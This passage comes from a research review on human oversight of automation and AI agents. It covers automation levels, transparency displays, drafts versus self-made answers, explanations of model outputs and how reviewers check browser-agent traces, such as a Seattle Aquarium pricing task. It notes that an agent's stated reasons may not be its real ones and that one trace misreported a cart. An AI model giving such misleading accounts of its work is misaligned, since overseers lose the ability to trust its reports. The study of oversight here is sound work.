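| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped until it failed, and then it made things worse. Onnasch and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees have farther to fall. The reduction in workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

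The results behind these averages vary considerably. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, awareness and recovery both tended to fall as automation increased (τ = −0.84 for each), one of the stronger negative results. But in a later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), awareness tended to rise with automation (τ = +0.60) and recovery barely changed. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, two found that it rose and four found no relationship.

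Another problem with the awareness figure is that Onnasch and colleagues treated errors, such as following the automation's bad advice, as evidence about awareness alongside SAGAT scores. Dekker and Hollnagel objected that it is circular to infer low awareness from an error and then use low awareness to explain errors. The result for performance after a failure avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on any measure of awareness.

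Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a point at which the damage becomes severe, and thought it lay between analysing information and choosing an action. In experiments that compared systems on either side of this line, the average τ for performance after a failure was −0.90. They suggested that people remember what they work out for themselves better than what they are given. If so, a queue that groups suspicious cases should harm a reviewer's understanding less than one that also proposes a verdict. The finding is plausible but needs more support, because only two of the six experiments in this comparison measured performance after a failure, and both came from members of Onnasch's own research group in Berlin.

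Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such results can predict what happens in complex workplaces. They hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would prefer to derive design principles from studies of complex work. Their worry is reasonable, since 14 of the 18 experiments used students as participants. But Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the trade-off differed in the few experiments with experts.

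They also checked whether the quality of the display changed the effect of automation. They found no difference, but had too few experiments to conclude that displays don't matter. Other researchers have tested this directly by keeping the automation the same and changing the information it displayed.

### How much the automation shows

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what an automated agent should tell its operator. Its three levels correspond to perception, comprehension and projection in Endsley's model of situation awareness. The agent shows its goal and current plan at level 1, adds its reasons at level 2, and adds the outcome it expects at level 3, often with some indication of uncertainty. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency and Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) extended the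 model to two-way communication.

Researchers use the term transparency for an automated system's disclosure of what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. At level 1, the shop's coding agent would announce that it was about to change a line in the test file. At level 2, it would add that the test assumed the old date rule. At level 3, it would say that it expected all 215 tests to pass but was unsure about orders that arrive in two parcels.

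In a typical experiment, participants defend a military base with unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. An automated agent proposes plans, some of which are wrong, and the participant has to pick the best. Researchers count how often people accept a good proposal and how often they reject a bad one. They need both figures because a display that merely made the agent look impressive would lead people to accept more bad proposals as well as more good ones.

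Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published from 2000 to January 2021 and found that the effects of transparency depended on what participants had to do:

| Participants' task | Studies | Correct use or performance | Workload | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the agent's proposals | 6 | Usually better | No change | Mixed |
| Supervise the agent and step in | 5 | Mostly better | Mostly lower | Mostly faster |
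| Only watch the agent | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed | Rarely measured |

Three of the experiments in which the system made proposals found that transparency helped people both accept good proposals and reject bad ones. None found that it increased workload, even though people had more to read. The evidence is weakest for people who only watched the system, as many reviewers of AI agents increasingly do.

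In one condition of an experiment, a robot told its operator that it saw an obstacle and was turning. In another, it added that it was turning to avoid a collision. Adding the reason made no difference to situation awareness, presumably because the operators had already guessed it. An explanation can help only if it contains something the operator wouldn't have assumed anyway.

The most relevant experiments for AI agents may be three that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed nuclear plant operators. In two of them, operators received extra information about the automation of individual components, much of it shown next to those components on their displays. They responded faster to problems, noticed more deviations and reported less workload. When spoken messages included the cause of an equipment failure as well as what had failed, operators also rated their situation awareness higher,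 though this was on SART, a self-report scale.

In the third experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant during a cold start-up. Separate displays, which worked like trace viewers, showed which part of its sequence the agent was executing, what it had done and what it still had to do. The displays didn't improve operators' awareness or performance, and operators who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of its information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators couldn't easily monitor the agent and the plant at once, and that the displays drew their attention away from the plant. A developer has a similar problem when watching an agent's commentary scroll past in one window while the code changes in another.

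Tallying results in this way gives a small effect the same weight as a large one. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined the effect sizes from ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This doesn't show that transparency has no effect, because the average will also be uncertain if the right information helps in one task and an extra screen distracts people in another.

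Later experiments have mostly favoured transparency. In van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, 34 ship navigators supervised a system that steered to avoid collisions. The amount of information about the system's reasoning affected their situation awareness and performance but not their workload. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (2024) reports that showing operators how confident the system was did not help them use it more accurately, while other information about the system did. A confidence figure might tell operators when to be careful, but it doesn't give them any reasoning to check.

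The benefits of transparency are moderate. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) reports an effect of d = 0.43 (a little under half a standard deviation) on the accuracy of automation use, based on its research group's earlier work. Much of the recent evidence comes from variations on one task, in which students choose between two unmanned vehicles.

### Changing the display and the work separately

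A product update often changes both the display and the division of work between user and agent. When Claude Code stopped asking users to approve most actions, for example, they lost both the decision and the screen that had made them look at the action. If users then understood their agents less well, it would be hard to tell which loss was responsible. Most transparency experiments have a similar limitation, because the agent always makes a recommendation and only the accompanying information varies.

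*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separately varied whether a system recommended an option and what additional information it showed. In each of 120 missions, 142 students chose the better of two unmanned vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Conditions along the route, such as traffic, could change these figures. The system recommended a vehicle in half of the missions. One group of students saw no additional information, another saw bars showing the system's final score for each vehicle, and a third saw how the system had calculated those scores.

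Suppose a vehicle needs 40 minutes and traffic will add 15 (these figures are invented), but the system has overlooked the traffic. The simpler display would show a bar at 40, and the student would have to work out that it should be at 55. The detailed display would show the same bar with no traffic symbol above it, so the student could see both that the score was wrong and what the system had left out.

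| | No additional information | Final scores | Scores and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct decision | 14.2 seconds | 19.9 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |

Students who saw the calculation were over four seconds faster than those who saw only its results, and they found the work less demanding, even though the detailed display took up more of the screen. Students with no additional information were faster still. The detailed and results-only displays did not differ detectably in how well students judged whether the system's information was accurate, so the detailed display apparently let them check it just as well in less time.

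Recommendations, a form of automation, raised the share of correct vehicle choices from 85% to 89%. But with a recommendation, students were slightly worse at telling whether the system's information was accurate (93% against 94%). This fits the idea that people examine evidence less closely when they are given a conclusion, though a one-point difference would hardly matter in practice.

Gegoff and colleagues found that additional information improved students' accuracy only when they also received a recommendation, which partly replicated the team's earlier results. They had expected the information to help most when students had to decide without a recommendation. They conclude that information and recommendations work best together. That may be too strong, because their direct test of whether the benefit of information differed with and without a recommendation was not statistically significant.

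The Army experiment also varied both factors. In some sessions, a panel showed the software's estimate of the pilot's workload and the thresholds at which it would take over a task. Separately, the software either suggested taking over or did so automatically. Average comprehension scores were 0.84 out of 1 when pilots controlled the handover and 0.64 when they didn't. This supports keeping people involved in decisions, but the gap may partly reflect how comprehension was tested. At least one question was about which tasks had been automated, and pilots who had operated the switches themselves would already know.

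Vogl and colleagues report higher average projection scores with the panel (0.63) than without it (0.29), yet they conclude that pilots were better at projection without it and recommend hiding it by default. Comprehension was somewhat lower with the panel (0.70 against 0.78). Until the researchers explain the discrepancy in the projection results, their experiment is poor evidence for hiding information from operators.

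### Short sessions and long jobs

The experiment by Gegoff and colleagues lasted two and a half hours, and the Army pilots worked in ten-minute blocks, whereas a reviewer may use the same tool every working day for a year.

Gegoff and colleagues' system also failed far more often than a good AI agent would. It recommended the wrong vehicle in 17.5% of missions, so a student saw about 10.5 wrong recommendations in a single sitting of 60 missions. A reviewer who sees a serious failure about every 20 working days would need about 210 working days to see as many. The students also learned after every mission whether the system had been right, whereas a reviewer who approves a bad change may never find out.

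Under these conditions, people have little opportunity to get used to a reliable system and stop checking it, and an afternoon is too short for them to forget much of what they know. Endsley and Kiris showed that passive work can quickly reduce a person's grasp of the current situation. The slower loss of knowledge that worried Bainbridge and Snellman takes months to develop, so these experiments can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

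Reviewers could also improve with time. Someone who finds a detailed display tiring on the first day may read it at a glance after a month, and reviewers might learn from the first serious failure they see. Earlier research found that experiencing a failure during training changes how people use automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included such training. Even the nuclear operators, who were licensed to run a plant, were new to the agent that ran it for them.

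The laboratory automation was also easier to understand than a language model. Gegoff and colleagues' system erred by missing a factor or miscalculating its effect, and the detailed display showed accurately what it had done. An AI agent can fail in ways nobody has listed, and its stated reasons may not be the real ones.

Most of these experiments measured whether people made good decisions or knew what was going on, rather than whether they understood why the automation behaved as it did. Gegoff and colleagues came close to testing that understanding when they asked students whether the system's information was accurate. They could also have asked which factor the system had missed, and what it would do on a mission with the same kind of traffic. Asking the same people again after three months of daily use would show whether a better display keeps them looking for causes once the system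 is nearly always right.

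## Experiments on people who start from a machine's draft

A forecaster who opens a grid already filled with guidance starts from a draft, as does a reviewer who opens an agent's finished code. If people learn about a problem mainly by working on it, correcting a ready answer should teach them less than producing one. Experimenters have tested this with pilots, laboratory technologists, radiologists and programmers, usually by comparing people who receive a machine's answer with people who must work out more of the answer themselves.

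### Pilots planning around storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather while thinking aloud. Ten pilots used each version of the planning software:

- **Sketching only:** The pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The computer filled in the fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes.
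- **Route on request:** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestion:** The computer also displayed a route of its own as soon as the case opened.

All three versions had the same weather maps, so any differences came from the planning tools and not from the information available.

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland, Oregon, to the Midwest, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with a route finder took the computer's route, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the sketchers chose that route, and six kept farther away. The sketchers had to pick each leg separately, and at one navigation point they could see that the shorter leg ran near the forecast storm, which made them ask what would happen if the storm moved farther than predicted.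 Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on a national map, saw that it missed the storm and accepted the route.

Both routes were reasonable, so this did no harm. But in the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer suggested a poor route when one to the west was clearly better. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested going east, through a gap between two severe thunderstorms that might merge.

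| Pilots out of ten | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned routes in more than one direction, case 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Chose the poor eastern route in case 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The pilots who received a suggestion explored less than the sketchers in the first two cases but more in the last two. The counting method may explain part of this reversal, since these pilots began with one route on the screen and probably needed to add only one more. Nine of the ten looked at an alternative in case 3, but four of them still chose the poor route. Several had planned a western route and rejected it only because it ran into moderate turbulence near the end. They then went back to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was. One said afterwards that he would have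 preferred to go west.

Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. These pilots hadn't accepted the suggestion blindly, but it had become the route they would take unless something else looked better.

With groups of ten, a gap at least as large as four against one would turn up about 30% of the time even if the software made no difference. The evidence from the first case is stronger, because the groups' choices differed far more and the pilots' comments show how the difference arose.

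Sketching also had drawbacks. In case 2, four of the ten sketchers went south, where headwinds added about 3% to fuel use and eight minutes to the flight, while 19 of the 20 pilots with a route finder took the better northern route. Three of the sketchers never opened the wind map. In case 3, one sketcher chose the poor route without any suggestion, by picking the safest-looking next leg each time and never comparing whole routes.

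The pilots didn't have to explain why the computer had recommended an eastern route. Their explanations would have shown whether those who rejected the route understood the program's weakness or just disliked the look of the weather.

### Software that criticises instead of proposing

Software can also help after a person has answered. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes programs that review a decision the user has proposed, point out risks and suggest alternatives.

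Smith, one of the flight-planning researchers, and colleagues at Ohio State University compared this approach with a more conventional one in a pilot study from the 1990s that the journal put online much later. In *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020), 32 medical technologists identified antibodies in patients' blood with the help of software. One version completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. The other monitored the technologist's own analysis and commented on mistakes. Technologists made 29% more errors with the version that completed parts of the analysis than with the one that commented on mistakes.

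That comparison doesn't show whether the critic was better than no software. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports a further experiment in which technologists with a critiquing system misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases than technologists working without any support.

The refund shop example shows how a critic could also help someone understand a faulty system. A customer ordered 35 days ago and received the parcel 20 days ago. The reviewer counts from the delivery date, finds that ten days remain, and approves the refund. The software still counts from the order date, so it flags the request as five days late. Having just done the count, the reviewer can fairly easily guess which date the software used. A reviewer who first saw "Refused: too late" might not have counted at all.

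With a critic, though, the person has to produce an answer and then gets immediate feedback on it. The antibody experiments can't separate the effects of these two steps, so some of the benefit might come from feedback that would work just as well in a different kind of interface.

### Answering before the machine does

A simpler change is to keep the machine's answer as it is but show it later. Mitchell and colleagues cite anchoring research that found people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own.

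In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested how the timing of AI findings affected 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others had to record a provisional reading first. Those who recorded a reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step didn't make them slower.

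So answering first makes people more independent, but not always more accurate. Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans for a single finding and gets 950 right. Readers who commit to an answer first reject 20 more of its 50 wrong answers, but also 2% more of its right answers. They gain 20 correct readings and lose 950 × 0.02 = 19, a net gain of one. If the system got only 800 scans right, readers with the same rates of rejection would gain 80 correct readings and lose 16. The case for answering first as a way to raise accuracy therefore gets weaker as AI improves.

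Recording an answer before seeing the AI's may still help readers understand the AI. They can see exactly where its answer differs from theirs, whereas if they saw its answer first, they might never notice that they would have said something else. A run of similar disagreements is a good place to start looking for a cause.

Requiring a first judgement is one kind of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with ordinary AI advice and explanations. The 199 participants chose which ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that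 reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than people who don't.

Because of these poor ratings, a company that chooses its review tool by asking reviewers which one they like could easily end up with the one that makes them think least.

### Programmers and generated code

The experiments on pilots and radiologists mostly measured decisions. Those on programmers came closer to measuring what people learned, because they included a test afterwards.

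In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

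The average conceals large differences in how people used it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
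| Let the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people in the first and fourth rows both started from finished code, but one group scored more than twice as high as the other, so what they did with the draft seems to have mattered a great deal. However, the 86% is the average of only two people, who chose to ask questions themselves and may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The experiment shows that access to the assistant reduced learning on average, but not that telling everyone to ask follow-up questions would prevent it.

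Learning a library is also different from understanding a particular program, which *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested with 54 computer science students. The students built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered questions about their own code.

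Agent users scored much lower on recognising what was in their code and on explaining what parts of it were for, but they did not do clearly worse on questions about how the website would behave if a piece of code changed. One possible reason is that the students could see the relevant snippet while answering, so they could work out the effect without remembering the code. This exception is important here because those questions are close to asking what a system would do if an input changed.

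The agent's interface let users accept all its edits at once, accept them one file at a time, or send another prompt, which accepted the edits automatically. Students who accepted edits file by file at least once averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, against 62% for those who let edits through automatically at least once. The file-by-file reviewers had also scored higher on a background quiz, so the interface doesn't explain the whole gap. Reviewing each edit may help comprehension, but these students still scored below the average for chatbot users, who wrote the code.

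The chatbot users had no unaided group to compare with, and the difference might be smaller with a chatbot that wrote longer passages. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) used a more direct comparison. Each of 35 participants wrote one short program alone, wrote another with an AI chat, and read only the task description for a third. The experimenter then planted errors in the two programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

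| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Code written with AI was harder for participants to check than code they had written themselves, but much easier than unfamiliar code. They had evidently learned something from prompting, testing and fitting the code together. Memory explains part of the advantage of self-written code. Participants said they had remembered the original for 59% of the errors they found in self-written code, compared with 34% in code written with AI.

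Many reviewers of AI agents, like people reading unfamiliar code, didn't write the work they are reviewing, and if it came through a queue, they didn't prompt the agent either. A good deal of understanding may depend on taking part in the work before it reaches the review screen. Comparing these reviewers only with people who wrote everything themselves can hide this, because it makes drafting and reviewing look like the only options.

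None of these three experiments tested whether people understood the AI. A student could know every line of a website without knowing what the agent would do with the next request, and someone who had learned from long experience that the agent tends to add features nobody asked for could still score badly on the code. Knowing the work well probably helps a reviewer notice the agent's mistakes, which is usually the first step towards explaining them, but the experiments did not test this.

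### Skills after months of AI help

The best-known evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the live video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

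That is about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations. If the doctors had become worse at searching, that would be a serious drawback of a tool that helps them while it is switched on. But the study, which covered 1,443 patients, was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have differed between the periods with and without AI. The marks on the video also aren't quite a draft, because the doctor still has to move the camera and search. The result is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose.

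Such trials are rare because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, controlled experiments can measure what people learn but not at the scale at which they now use AI. Companies' usage records cover that scale but don't show what anyone learned. The paper's overview of the experiments finds that AI help often improves immediate performance but leaves people's later unaided ability unchanged or lower, depending on how they interact with the AI.

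### Order, effort and feedback

Physical effort doesn't seem to protect understanding. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, nine people pasted the assistant's code and nine typed it out by hand. Those who typed took longer but did no better on the quiz. A review tool that only slows people down, for instance by adding a second confirmation box, might not improve their understanding either.

Feedback from one's own mistakes is a more promising explanation. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what was wrong, while the typical AI user ran into one. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding errors. Some of Oertel and colleagues' participants also said they knew where to look for planted errors because they had made similar mistakes while writing. These comparisons are exploratory, and the people who made more errors also did more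 of the programming. But they fit the results for critiquing software, which alerts people to mistakes after they have made them.

Whether people see the machine's answer before or after making their own attempt most clearly affects how independently they judge. The effect of this order on learning is less clear. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the group of AI users with the highest average score got the answer first and questioned it afterwards, though the group had only two people. Sketching a route, recording a provisional diagnosis and asking why a piece of code works all give people an expectation that the next result can contradict. The successful designs may have this in common, but no experiment has varied it separately from the order and the amount of work.

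A draft can also be harmless, or helpful, when the person doesn't need to learn the part it replaces. The pilots with a route finder avoided headwinds that several of those who sketched routes had overlooked, and pilots don't have to be good at comparing hundreds of possible routes by hand. Oertel and colleagues' participants saved about ten minutes on a program by using AI and then spent only 30 seconds longer looking for errors in it. They missed an average of 0.8 out of four errors, compared with about 0.5 without AI, so whether the time saved was worth it depends on how much harm an error would do.

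Some people even learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied a new topic and wrote an essay on it. Those with access to AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, and the gain lasted at least a week, partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information. The programmers who let the assistant do everything also saved time, but they had been told to finish as fast as possible, as many employers also tell reviewers to do.

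## Experiments on explanations and on traces of AI agents

The two programmers with the highest average quiz score in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had asked the assistant to explain code it had written, but many review tools show explanations automatically. Researchers spent years testing explanations of single predictions, such as the price of an apartment, and have recently begun to test displays of everything an AI agent did.

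### Explanations of single predictions

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) measured people's mental models directly. The researchers played 17 people up to eight songs that a music recommender had picked, gave them paper sheets explaining the choices, and asked after each song why the program had chosen it. Each participant's score was the number of correct statements they made about the program minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

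The researchers varied how truthfully the explanations described the program (soundness) and how much of it they covered (completeness). The recommender combined 100 decision trees to choose songs, so a sheet that gave a single rule about loudness was easy to read but not very sound. Three of the four highest scores came from people given the most sound and most complete explanations, although the researchers had expected a medium amount of both qualities to work best. People given sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores.

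With only four or five people in each group, this ranking is uncertain. But all 17 participants at some point assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though everyone had a sheet listing the features it used. People evidently fill gaps in their mental models with guesses even when they have the correct information.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that understanding a system better might not help people catch its errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some people could see the formula, which used either two or eight facts about the apartment. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the formula would predict,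 saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at predicting its output, a test known as forward simulation. But the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Although people who could see the formula had the cause of this error on their screens, their estimates were closer to the inflated price than those of people who couldn't see the formula.

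The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, a note saying that the apartment was unusual nearly eliminated the difference. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they encountered the formula, and those who could see it then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. A review tool may therefore need to draw attention to unusual cases as well as explain how the system works.

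A better mental model doesn't always lead to better predictions. According to *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), redesigned explanations of a game-playing agent raised people's scores on the concepts behind its behaviour. However, these explanations included the agent's five best options from its previous move, and people tended to predict that it would choose one of them next. On one turn, the game had changed so much that the agent's next move wasn't among those five. Only 8 of the 35 people with the redesigned explanations predicted the move, compared with 20 of the 34 with the original ones.

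Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied decisions instead of mental models. They pointed out that earlier experiments in which explanations helped had used AI systems much more accurate than the participants, so anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI would improve their results. They therefore chose problems on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test.

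On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, highlighting the words behind the AI's answer helped people when that answer was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, which may have kept the highlighting from misleading them.

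### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a model's help. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had links to sources.

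| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as in the older experiments. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation undid most of that reduction.

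Most people (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources and didn't open them. The difference may partly reflect who chose to click.

Some explanations contradicted themselves, which helped people catch errors. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at only about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations had such contradictions, so the gap may be partly due to those particular questions.

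In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately chose problems that participants couldn't check for themselves. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged a model's answers to hard maths and science problems, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

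The paper gives each group's overall accuracy and the share of right answers it accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, these figures determine the share of wrong answers accepted. For example, the group with the full trace was 60.4% accurate and accepted 76.0% of right answers, so it rejected 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8% of wrong answers and accepted the other 55.2%.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
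|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments improve their judgement. But their results for traces are better than this suggests. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, and they were as accurate overall as people who saw both sides. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, which matters most if wrong answers are dangerous. However, each figure for wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

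The layout of the reasoning also matters. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people six formats of reasoning, all generated with GPT-5. In one format, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out, and in another it split the problem into smaller ones. The plainest format that showed any reasoning was a sequence of steps. The researchers planted one error in each of 42 otherwise correct traces and asked people to find it.

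Participants preferred the plans and smaller problems, but they detected and located errors better in the simple sequence. With the formats they preferred, they also raised more false alarms on correct traces and had high trust but little willingness to check. People had also disliked the most effective cognitive forcing designs.

More detail can help if people control how fast it arrives. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports that people who opened a detailed explanation step by step took in significantly more content than people with a summary, and found it about as demanding. People who got all the detail at once didn't consistently write better critiques than those with the summary. This refines Kulesza and colleagues' finding that completeness helps, because a complete explanation is useful only if people read it.

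Asking people how much they trust an AI may not show how well they oversee it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust mainly followed whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when they had missed a flaw in its reasoning. Distrust also doesn't necessarily make people check the model's work. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a display that matched each claim in a model's answer with evidence from scholarly papers. The study's 26 participants trusted the model less with this display (d = 0.44), but the researchers detected no change in how much participants relied on the model's text. Learning the new display may have taken time that participants needed for editing.

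Recent experiments have largely confirmed that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but they have also found several kinds of information that help. In November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still described the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting. It cites an experiment in which explanations helped people use AI support more efficiently, as well as Bansal and colleagues' less encouraging results.

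### A family trip to the aquarium

An agent's trace is usually much longer than an explanation of one answer, and most of it can be correct even when the result is wrong. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, ran three studies in which 12 people each time checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Its ordinary display lists the plan, every action and frequent summaries next to screenshots of the pages it visited.

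In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and would visit four times in a year.

The arithmetic is easy:

saving = 4 × (price of one day's tickets for the family) − price of the annual passes

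With invented prices, an adult's ticket might cost $40 and the five-year-old's $28, while the two-year-old gets in free and the passes cost $300. One visit costs 2 × 40 + 28 = $108, four visits cost $432, and the family saves $132. But the answer depends on details that the request left out or that the agent may fail to find:

| What the agent uses | Four visits | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| The prices above | $432 | $132 |
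| A guess that the child pays half the adult price | $400 | $100 |
| A local residents' discount of $6 a ticket | $360 | $60 |
| Weekend prices, $5 more per ticket | $492 | $192 |

The second row is an error. The last two rows could be right for a family that lives nearby or can go only on weekends. All four would include a tidy list of steps and correct multiplication.

The real agent had similar trouble. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated the child's price because it couldn't find it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust the result anyway.

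People did better when they could easily see whether the task was done. Only one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart ended in an error, because the participant believed a trace that listed three added items when the cart contained only two. Five of ten attempts to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site were wrong, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the relevant section.

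### Flowchart, citations or specification

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays and let participants open the full trace beside them. In the aquarium case, they would work as follows:

- The flowchart shows the main actions as linked boxes, such as finding the ticket prices, finding the pass price and calculating the difference. Clicking on a box brings up its screenshots.
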